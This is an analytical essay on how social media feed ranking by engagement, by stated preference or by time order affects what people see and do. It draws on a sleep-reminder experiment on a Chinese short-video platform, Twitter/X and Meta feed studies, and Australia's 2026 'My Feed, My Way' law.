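Companies can also choose which survey question to ask. Bakhshi and colleagues favour asking viewers about returning because it predicts retention better than asking whether a video was worth the time. That makes commercial sense, but it turns the survey into another way of predicting behaviour, and surveys were attractive because they might reveal something behaviour doesn't. If what viewers want on reflection sometimes conflicts with retention, a company that picks its questions this way will tend to discard the ones that reveal the conflict.

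The published gains are still evidence that some changes can please both viewers and the company. But they can't show how common such changes are, or what a feed would look like if the company followed survey answers even when that meant losing users.

### Letting people ask for topics

A company can also let people request what they want without a survey. In October 2022 Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons to posts, later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested" (Meta, *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*, 2022). Meta noted that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind, which is good evidence that a like isn't always a request for more.

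Instagram's newer "Your Algorithm" control shows users the topics it has inferred they like and lets them add or remove topics. Instagram started testing it on Reels in October 2025, extended it to Explore in April 2026 and brought it to the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Users still couldn't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that further experiments also failed to meet some of users' biggest requests.

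In October 2026 Facebook began letting people tell a chatbot in their own words what they want to see. These requests immediately affect both the main feed and Reels, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post as interesting or not. At a calm moment, a person could ask for more chemistry and less gossip, much as Quickflix customers put documentaries in their queues, but they could just as easily ask for more comedy.

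There is little public evidence yet of how many people use these controls or what effect they have, but few people used earlier ones. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at most a few per cent of users had touched any control other than following accounts. A Meta document from 2021 shows the effect of default settings. Only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts, but when Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. One platform had increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find. The workshop participants foresaw controls based on language models, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences to use them.

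Controls can improve a feed even if few people use them, because a model can learn from those who do. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on negative feedback, such as clicks on the "X" that removes a post. People gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Using the model in ranking still raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

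Topic requests may have a less lasting effect. When someone adds an interest on Facebook, the system gives that topic extra weight only for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Someone who asks for documentaries but keeps swiping past them may therefore end up with much the same feed as before.

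## A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

A platform can also try to improve a feed by adding worthwhile items without changing the ranking objective. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms did this with videos urging people to go to sleep. The campaign increased late-night viewing, and late-night use was still higher eight weeks after it ended.

Twenty-eight celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded the videos, which generally lasted less than 30 seconds. They told viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time for bed. The platform promoted the campaign as a public service and also ran it as an experiment. From 29 April to 6 May it randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to a campaign group and kept the usual ranking for the other 90%. Researchers working with the platform then compared 100,000 active users from each group.

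For the campaign group, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the score that its value formula gave the reminder videos:

score = usual score + fixed bonus

The bonus ended for each person once a reminder had appeared in their feed, and it didn't guarantee that one would. During the campaign, 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the comparison group. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the bonus directly changed at most one recommendation in 400 on a single day, or one in 3,200 over the whole campaign.

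| Campaign group compared with the rest | Campaign week | First week after | Sixth week after | Eighth week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +6.9% | +4.8% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear difference |

The average user spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, so a 2.18% increase adds less than two and a half minutes a day. The platform assigned people at random, so the bonus almost certainly increased late-night use. The lasting effect on total use is less certain because the difference fell just short of statistical significance in three of the first six weeks after the campaign.

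The averages include many people who never saw a reminder. Among those who saw one because of the bonus, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% during the campaign. But the reminders may have worked as intended on a few people. Among users who hadn't opened the app late at night in the week before the campaign, those in the campaign group used it about 2% less at night, though this result is borderline.

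### How the recommender may have learned from the reminders

The researchers attribute the increase to forced exploration, in which an outside change makes a recommender show items it would not have chosen, and the recommender then learns from the response. Before the campaign, the system had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether those users liked them. Its low estimate of their interest kept such videos out of their feeds, which prevented it from collecting better evidence.

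The bonus put a celebrity in front of these people, and many of them watched. The system trained on their viewing and raised its estimate of their interest in celebrities and related subjects. Since its objective was still engagement, it served them more of both, and they found more to watch at 2 a.m. In Besbes and colleagues' model, a platform may never try out documentaries because the trial would lose too many plays. Here the sleep campaign's bonus had the effect of such a trial for celebrity content, though it was introduced for another reason.

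It is less obvious why the system hadn't corrected its estimate through ordinary use. The researchers' model assumes that a recommender combines old and new evidence like this:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × the share that recent viewing points to

Here w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when recent viewing is more informative. The platform changes the feed only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold. Smaller differences fall in what the researchers call the inaction zone.

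Suppose a woman would spend the most time watching if celebrity videos made up 10% of her feed, but the system estimates that share at 2%. In an ordinary week, w is 0.05, so the estimate rises only to 2.4%. This increase is below the threshold of two percentage points, so her feed stays the same. During the campaign, w is 0.5, so the estimate rises to 6% and her feed changes. When the bonus ends, the system keeps the new estimate and continues to show her more celebrity videos than it did before the campaign.

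The threshold represents the cost of retraining and other obstacles to changing a feed. The researchers didn't observe it, and the story doesn't strictly depend on it, because slow learning from ordinary viewing would have much the same effect. A bigger problem is that one clip provides very little evidence compared with hundreds of other videos a day. Perhaps a response to the first celebrity led the system to try a second and then a third, each adding data, but this is conjecture.

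### Evidence from the feeds

If the system had revised its view of people's tastes, the mix of videos in their feeds should have changed, and it did.

| Category | Share of recommendations without the campaign | Relative change, campaign week | Relative change, next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
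| Sports | 1.83% | +1.2% | +1.3% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.3% | −1.0% |
| Dance | 1.90% | −1.4% | −0.7% |
| Civic news | 4.85% | −1.1% | −0.9% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.8% | −1.3% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

Entertainment's share rose from about 35.6% to 35.8%, or one extra video in 400, counting film and television, short dramas and comedy as well as the six kinds of entertainment in the table. If the whole change came from the sixth of the group who saw a reminder because of the bonus, those people got about six extra entertainment videos per 400. The share of news fell, but people were shown slightly more news videos because they used the app for longer.

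Games gained proportionally more than celebrity videos did. To explain this, the researchers measured how often each category had appeared alongside celebrity videos in the feeds of people who liked celebrities. Categories that had appeared with celebrity videos more often gained more, as one would expect if the system had begun to treat people as celebrity fans.

But the time of day could also explain part of the shift. The ranking takes it into account, and the campaign group did more of its viewing at night. If feeds at 3 a.m. usually contain more games and less news than feeds at breakfast, the daily mix would change even if the system had learned nothing. The category figures cover whole days, so they can't separate the two explanations.

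The researchers also found that conversion rates, the share of recommended videos that people played, rose in almost every category. The size of the rise had no clear link to how closely a category was related to celebrities. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the rates should have risen most for celebrity videos and similar subjects. The researchers infer that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. The same pattern would appear if people had become more inclined to watch anything. The researchers concede that they can't fully exclude this, although viewing of live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, stayed the same.

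As their last piece of evidence, the researchers compare five groups of users, divided by how much celebrity content their feeds contained before the campaign. The share of celebrity content rose by 1.7% in the middle group, by only 0.6% in the two groups that had the least, and hardly at all in the group that had the most. The researchers argue that the system had the most to learn about people in the middle. But the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. The theory could also have explained the opposite result, because a feed with few celebrities may mean that the system has little information about someone's interest in them, or that it has strong evidence they have none.

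### Novelty, habit and spillovers

Because the platform assigned the bonus at random, the experiment shows that the bonus changed both how long people watched and what the system recommended. The platform didn't vary the recommendations separately, so the experiment can't show whether the new recommendations caused the longer viewing.

Two other explanations fit the timing poorly. If people had stayed up because the celebrity reminders were a novelty, the effect should have ended when the reminders did. If the clips had persuaded people that late-night viewing was worthwhile, that belief should also have worn off, probably within weeks.

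Habit is a harder explanation to rule out. In a 2020 experiment described in *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid American adults $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in a comparison group, about a fifth of the original effect. The payments gave people a reason to change their behaviour without directly altering any feed. On the Chinese platform, about a third of the late-night increase remained after six weeks, so habit alone might account for that much. The researchers who studied that platform reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix across 38 categories. That is a fair point unless watching later at night itself changed the mix. Habit also can't explain why late-night use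 rose in the first place.

The two groups may also have affected each other, because the platform trains its recommender on all users' viewing. If the campaign group's response raised the scores of certain videos, those videos would have risen in the comparison group's feeds too. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) uses the term "symbiosis bias" for errors that arise when groups in an experiment share training data. Here the sharing would probably have made the groups more alike, so the true effect would be larger than the measured one. The bias was probably small, since only a tenth of users were in the campaign group and each person's feed depends mostly on their own history.

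A YouTube experiment provides better evidence that a short intervention can retrain a feed. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024), Yu, Haroon and colleagues asked frequent users to install a browser extension and analysed data from 1,188 of them. For one group, the extension played videos from reliable news channels every ten minutes for two weeks, in a tab the user couldn't see. The share of news in this group's recommendations rose from 7.9% to 16.4%, then reached 19.0% in the week after the extension stopped playing the videos. The share of news in the videos they played themselves rose from 4.5% to 18.7%, then fell to 8.7%. Another group saw banners explaining the benefits of news, which had no clear effect.

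This experiment supports the idea that data from an intervention can keep shaping a feed after the intervention ends. It doesn't make the effect of one celebrity clip more plausible, because the extension repeatedly supplied false evidence of an interest in news. Yu and colleagues also found that ordinary viewing changed recommendations only slightly. When news's share of a person's viewing rose by one percentage point, its share of the next day's recommendations rose by about 0.02 points.

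### Worthy items and an unchanged objective

The sleep reminders were public-service messages featuring famous actors. Viewers produced the same engagement data whether they watched for the actor or for the advice, so a system that predicts engagement would rank the reminders like other videos of famous actors. Anyone who immediately took the advice closed the app, which an engagement objective counts as a poor result.

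Adding worthy items without changing the objective can therefore lead a recommender to supply more entertainment. A football star's appeal for blood donors might bring viewers more football, since the system can easily measure how long they watch football and its objective doesn't include whether they give blood. The risk depends on what the items have in common with things people like to watch. The news videos in the YouTube experiment led to more news, at least for a week.

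The platform's result also complicates the charge that engagement ranking shows people too much entertainment. If the researchers are right, the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and their feeds became better predictions of what they would watch. The old ranking seems to have fallen short of its own objective, as in Netflix's holdback test. Exploration can also be good for viewers. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports that, on another very large short-video platform, showing people items the system was unsure about made new and little-known videos easier to find and improved users' long-term experience.

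But the researchers' model defines a viewer's latent preference as the amount of celebrity content that makes them watch the most. How much someone watches at 3 a.m. is a doubtful guide to what they would choose on reflection, since they may be continuing only because each video draws them into the next. The experiment didn't measure satisfaction, regret or sleep, so it can't show whether the viewers were better off.

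The researchers suggest that companies could deliberately use such campaigns to discover tastes their systems have missed, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the purpose of the sleep campaign. A company could gain both good publicity and more viewing this way.

### Testing a campaign of this kind

A platform that wants people to sleep should measure when they stop using their phones and ask them the next day whether they had meant to stay up. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends outside surveys of regret, and treats widespread regret or loss of self-control as a sign that a design is failing its users. The platform should also track the mix of content. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) argues for measuring outcomes each time a company retrains its recommender, which would show when a change in the feed began.

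Eight weeks of measurement was too short, because late-night use was still higher when it ended. The Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a six-month test of different feed rankings, which its organisers considered long enough for novelty to wear off. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms keep some users free of design changes for at least 12 months.

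Extra groups would help to identify the cause. One group could see the same advice from unknown doctors, and another could see the celebrities talking about something other than sleep. If late-night use rose in both celebrity groups but not in the doctors' group, the message would have made little difference. To test whether the increase lasted because of what the recommender learned or because of viewers' habits, the platform could erase the campaign week's data from the profiles of a random half of the campaign group. If late-night use then fell in that half but not in the other, the recommender had been sustaining it.

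The platform should also compare reminders with tools that work outside the feed. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, and called for effective breaks, including at night, and changes to the recommender. A reminder video is even easier to dismiss, because one swipe skips it. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants an app for setting daily limits, which took effect the next day and usually couldn't be overridden immediately. Social media use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. The researchers had guided participants through setting the limits, so a button that users have to find in a menu would probably achieve less.

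## X, Facebook and Instagram: ranking by stated preference or by time

Text feeds carry more politics than short-video feeds, and on Twitter, ranking by engagement favoured anger. In February 2023, months before Twitter became X, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared its engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one and asked users which posts they wanted (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

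### Two feeds, judged by the same readers

The researchers recruited 806 American adults through a website for paid online tasks. Only people who said they followed 50 or more accounts and opened Twitter several times a week could take part. A browser extension copied the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid the page while it did so. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. They showed each person both sets in random order and asked the same questions about every post.

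Twitter's ranking at the time relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post, reposting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. For each post, participants reported which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. If they considered the post political, they also reported whether it attacked the side they opposed and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, so they couldn't select convenient results afterwards.

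The table shows how posts in the ranked feed differed from those in the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
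| Reader's view of their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Politics in Twitter's chronological feed was already quite hostile, and ranking made it more so. In the ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back. Instead, it increased every emotion they measured, including sadness and anxiety.

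The effects on satisfaction are small. The researchers scored participants' answers as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. If the standard deviation was 0.8 points, the drop of 0.18 standard deviations for political posts is about 0.14 points, equivalent to 14 in every 100 readers changing their answer from yes to indifferent. On the same assumption, the gain across all posts is equivalent to about five in every 100 changing from indifferent to yes.

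People rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall but its political posts lower, so its advantage must have come either from choosing non-political posts they liked more or from showing fewer political ones. The first possibility would fit the view that people simply want entertainment, because ranking by engagement would then serve readers reasonably well with jokes and hobbies and poorly with politics. The researchers didn't sort the non-political posts by subject, so this remains a guess.

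The result is clearer for politics. Twitter showed too many hostile political posts when judged against two baselines that critics use, a chronological feed and users' stated preferences. Ranking by engagement can therefore favour things other than entertainment. An insult to the other party and a comedy sketch both get reactions, and which does better depends on what people post and which reactions the company counts.

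The study has some limitations. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They judged every post, whereas people normally scroll past many without reading them. They may also have misread the emotions of the people who wrote the posts, although GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results when the researchers asked it the same questions about the text.

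### Ranking by what readers said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. They took the roughly 20 posts each person had judged, sorted them by whether the person wanted to see posts like them, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile posts than the engagement feed.

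But nearly all the reduction in partisan posts came from removing posts by the reader's opponents. Hostility fell because the new feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

A feed can become less hostile and more one-sided at the same time. Suppose a Democrat's feed has 20 posts, including three by Democrats attacking Republicans and two by Republicans attacking Democrats. The reader says they want to see the first three but not the other two. Ranking by these answers cuts hostile posts from five to three, but all three target Republicans, and the reader no longer sees any posts from Republicans.

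Engagement ranking had done the opposite, raising the share of political posts that came from the reader's opponents to 16%, from 11% in the chronological feed. People apparently react to opponents more than they want to hear from them. A reader who values exposure to opposing views might therefore prefer the engagement feed in this respect, but many of the opposing posts it showed were hostile, and hearing the other side mainly through its insults has little obvious value.

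This drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and readers' exposure to their own side didn't rise. The small pool of posts may also have exaggerated the problem. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of them, so a polite post from an opponent may seldom have been available. A platform choosing from millions of posts might find some from opponents that readers would welcome.

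The researchers ranked posts by people's actual survey answers, but a company would have to predict most of those answers with a model, and such predictions are weak. Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so we don't know whether people would have spent less time on it. Reducing hostility may not reduce engagement, however. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others in which moving hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how often they liked and shared posts.

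### Facebook and Instagram in time order

Time order is much easier to introduce than a ranking by stated preference, because it requires no predictions. The largest published test took place around the 2020 American election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes how academics working with Meta randomly gave some consenting users chronological feeds and left the rest with the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part from October to December, according to Princeton's public affairs school, where Guess works (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

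People with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on the apps than people with the usual ranking. Participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and those with chronological feeds spent 37% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79), according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. The volunteers were evidently heavy users, so the difference might not be the same for people who look at the apps only occasionally.

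Much of the time people stopped spending on these apps seems to have gone to other apps. Prithvi Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. Over roughly three months, that added 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube, or about five minutes a day in total. Both services rank by predicted interest, so people may have replaced some ranked posts on one app with ranked videos on another.

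The mix of posts changed too. The last column of the table applies the reported changes to the average shares.

| | Average share of feed | Change in time order | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Political content, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
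| Uncivil content, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Uncivil content, Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease | – |

The increase in politics suggests that Facebook's ranking had been showing people less of it than they would have seen based on their choice of friends and pages alone. The researchers assigned feeds at random, so the two groups should have had similar friends, followed similar pages and had similar posts available to them. If politics makes up 15.6% of the feed in time order and 13.5% after ranking, the ranking reduced its share by about 13%.

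The increase in political content under time order is the experiment's strongest evidence for the usual complaint about entertainment, but it is weak evidence because the researchers measured politics, untrustworthy sources and incivility, not entertainment. Comedy, family photographs or recipes could have taken the place of the missing politics in the engagement-ranked feed. Time order also favours accounts that post often, and in the weeks around a presidential election these would have included many campaigns and political pages. Part of the increase may therefore reflect how often those accounts posted rather than unmet demand for politics.

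Facebook's ranking in 2020 also took account of more than engagement. That spring, the company had already reduced the weight of predicted comments and reshares for political posts, after its 2018 formula rewarded arguments. It was also trying to limit false content, which would help explain why posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds when ranking was switched off. Switching off such a ranking removes these protections as well as the optimisation for engagement.

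Facebook's results are closest to Twitter's on incivility. Users with the usual ranking saw about 75% more uncivil content than those with time order, even though a smaller share of what they saw was political. Both can be true because people are also rude about subjects like football or parenting, and because a ranking can demote politics in general while favouring the angriest political posts. Uncivil content was a small share of either feed, though, and switching to time order didn't reduce it on Instagram.

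### Reasons to doubt the null result

Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes. People who think concern about ranking is overblown can reasonably cite this result, but it has several weaknesses.

Three months may be too short to change convictions people have held for years, especially during an election campaign that also reached them through television and conversation. Only the participants' own feeds changed. Their friends still had ranked feeds and presumably shared posts from them, so the participants' chronological feeds still included posts that ranking had helped select. The experiment also couldn't show how publishers would behave if nobody had a ranked feed and provocative posts no longer got extra reach.

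Meta's involvement is another concern. The academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Michael Wagner, a professor invited to observe the project, still concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. He also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, so his criticism concerns the choice of questions more than the reliability of the results.

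Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), reporting a later experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, argue that studies that switch ranking off can't detect effects that persist afterwards. If a ranked feed led someone to follow a dozen political activists, those activists' posts will still appear in the person's chronological feed.

X offers both a ranked and a chronological feed, so researchers could compare them without the company's cooperation. In summer 2023 they paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one, so the random assignment switched ranking on for some people and off for others.

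| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06, not significant |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | No clear effect |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | No clear effect |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | No clear effect |

Switching ranking on also made people's opinions of Ukraine's president more negative. It didn't change which party they supported or how they felt about the other party, so it affected their views on current issues rather than their political identity.

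Feeds were assigned at random only within each group, so people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who stayed with the default, and they may be easier or harder to influence. Still, the data on which accounts people followed supports the lasting-habits explanation. New users of the ranked feed followed more conservative activists, and users kept following such accounts after ranking was turned off.

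For the same reason, the chronological feed is a less reliable baseline for measuring how much entertainment ranking adds. Suppose someone joins a network to hear from ten friends, and over two years the ranked feed leads them to follow 40 comedians. Their chronological feed will then be mostly comedy. A researcher who compares the two feeds will find little difference and may conclude that ranking adds no entertainment, even though ranking led the person to follow the comedians. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study of X. They may have understated the effect of ranking, because the ranked feed can lead people to follow angry accounts, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too.

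Gauthier and colleagues also found that X's ranking demoted posts by traditional media and promoted conservative posts. This supports critics who want X to show more professional journalism, but the places that traditional media lost did not all go to light content.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model of X to estimate how a chronological feed would affect political debate as a whole. In the model, engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly over the prominent accounts people already follow, and the opposing camps become less separate. The model lets users see only prominent accounts they had previously reposted, so these changes come entirely from redistributing attention among those accounts. Real users might also respond by following other accounts or leaving, which the simulation doesn't capture.

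### Replies and the missing weights

X's ranking system learns from people's behaviour but still shows them posts they don't want, perhaps partly because it learns a lot from arguments. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 which of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature, mattered to them. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts those people followed, and checked which posts X's ranking promoted.

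The researchers compared the order of each person's values with the order in which those values appeared in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. The average was 0.30 for everything posted by followed accounts, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. It was −0.15 for the posts that the ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight positive match for Republicans.

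Replies may help explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but whether they replied was almost unrelated to agreement, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Someone who replies to posts to object to them would therefore be shown more of them. This fits what happened on Facebook after 2018, when the ranking gave comments heavy weight. But the study of X is observational, and replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions it recorded, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch.

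As with Facebook's points for comments, the weight X gives to replies can decide whether a joke or an insult ranks higher. Outsiders no longer know that weight, because X left the weights out of the code it released in 2026. The code still shows which signals X considers, and none of them is a survey answer. But without the weights, outsiders can't tell much about the resulting mix of posts.

The formula also changes often. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two changes that would make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Giving replies less weight might reduce the reward for provoking people, but it might also shift the feed towards posts that hold attention without prompting a response, as YouTube found with watch time. All the experiments on X and Twitter described here predate the changes, so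 their figures may no longer apply to the current feed.

### Australia's law

On 8 September 2026 the Australian government published a draft law, the Digital Duty of Care, that included a plan called "My Feed, My Way". Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed contains personalised recommendations (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). Most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless users asked for them (Pearlman, *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, 2026).

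The bill is now law. Parliament passed it on 25 November after the government reached a deal with the Greens (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026). Fines can reach 5% of a company's global revenue, whereas the September draft capped them at about A$109 million. People who suffer harm also gain a right to sue. Users won't see the new choice immediately, because the government has allowed 12 months before the rules take effect (GeekRadar, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*, 2026).

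How many people will switch depends heavily on how platforms ask. On X in 2023, about a quarter of the users in the experiment were already on the chronological feed, although it wasn't the default. The share could be higher with a notification that everybody has to answer, or lower if people can dismiss it with a tap. The Australian plan at least makes the choice last, so someone who prefers posts from accounts they follow can start with those every time they sign in without having to choose again.

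### Instagram's objection

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued against the plan two days after the government published it. At a press briefing, he said that engagement can fall by as much as 50% in a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He also said that content from companies, brands and publishers overwhelms such feeds.

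A fall of half is much larger than the fall of about a fifth in 2020. The figures needn't conflict, because engagement includes likes and comments as well as time, and "as much as" describes the worst case. Recommended videos also now take up much more of people's time on Instagram, so removing recommendations takes away more of what they came to see.

Constantin replies that Australia's legislators want less engagement, which is the very outcome Mosseri warns about. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, likewise suggests that less scrolling might be good for society even if it is bad for companies that sell advertising. Meta has promoted its AI by saying it gets people to spend more time on Instagram, so it is awkward for the company to present less time there as a loss to users.

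This answers the point about engagement well, but not the one about satisfaction. If a chronological feed frees people from videos they would rather not have watched, they should be at least as satisfied with the time that remains. If satisfaction falls sharply, the feed has probably also removed things they valued. Mosseri's claim is plausible for an app built around recommended video, but the Twitter experiment is a reason not to generalise from it. People there rated the ranked feed only slightly higher than the chronological one, and rated its political posts lower. People who spend less time on one app may also spend more on others, as the move to TikTok and YouTube in 2020 showed. A rule covering every large platform would leave fewer alternatives, but only for people who choose the chronological feed on each app.

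Mosseri's point about brands and publishers is harder to dismiss, since time order favours accounts that post often. Constantin answers that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, but concedes that they won't stop if the ranking is removed. Capping how many posts one account can place in a feed would help, without the need to predict engagement.

However, "publishers" include newspapers and broadcasters. Ten headlines in a row are clutter to someone who opened Instagram to see friends, but an improvement to a critic who thinks feeds carry too little news, provided people read them. A user who follows only comedians and footballers will get comedy and football whatever the order of the posts. The law gives people control over recommendations without requiring any particular mix of content, so its effect on entertainment will depend largely on which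 accounts Australians follow.

Comparing people who switch with those who don't would be a poor way to measure that effect, because the two groups will differ, perhaps in how much they already dislike recommended videos. Platforms could instead send the notification to a random half of users a few months before the rest, then compare what the two halves see, how long they stay and how satisfied they are.
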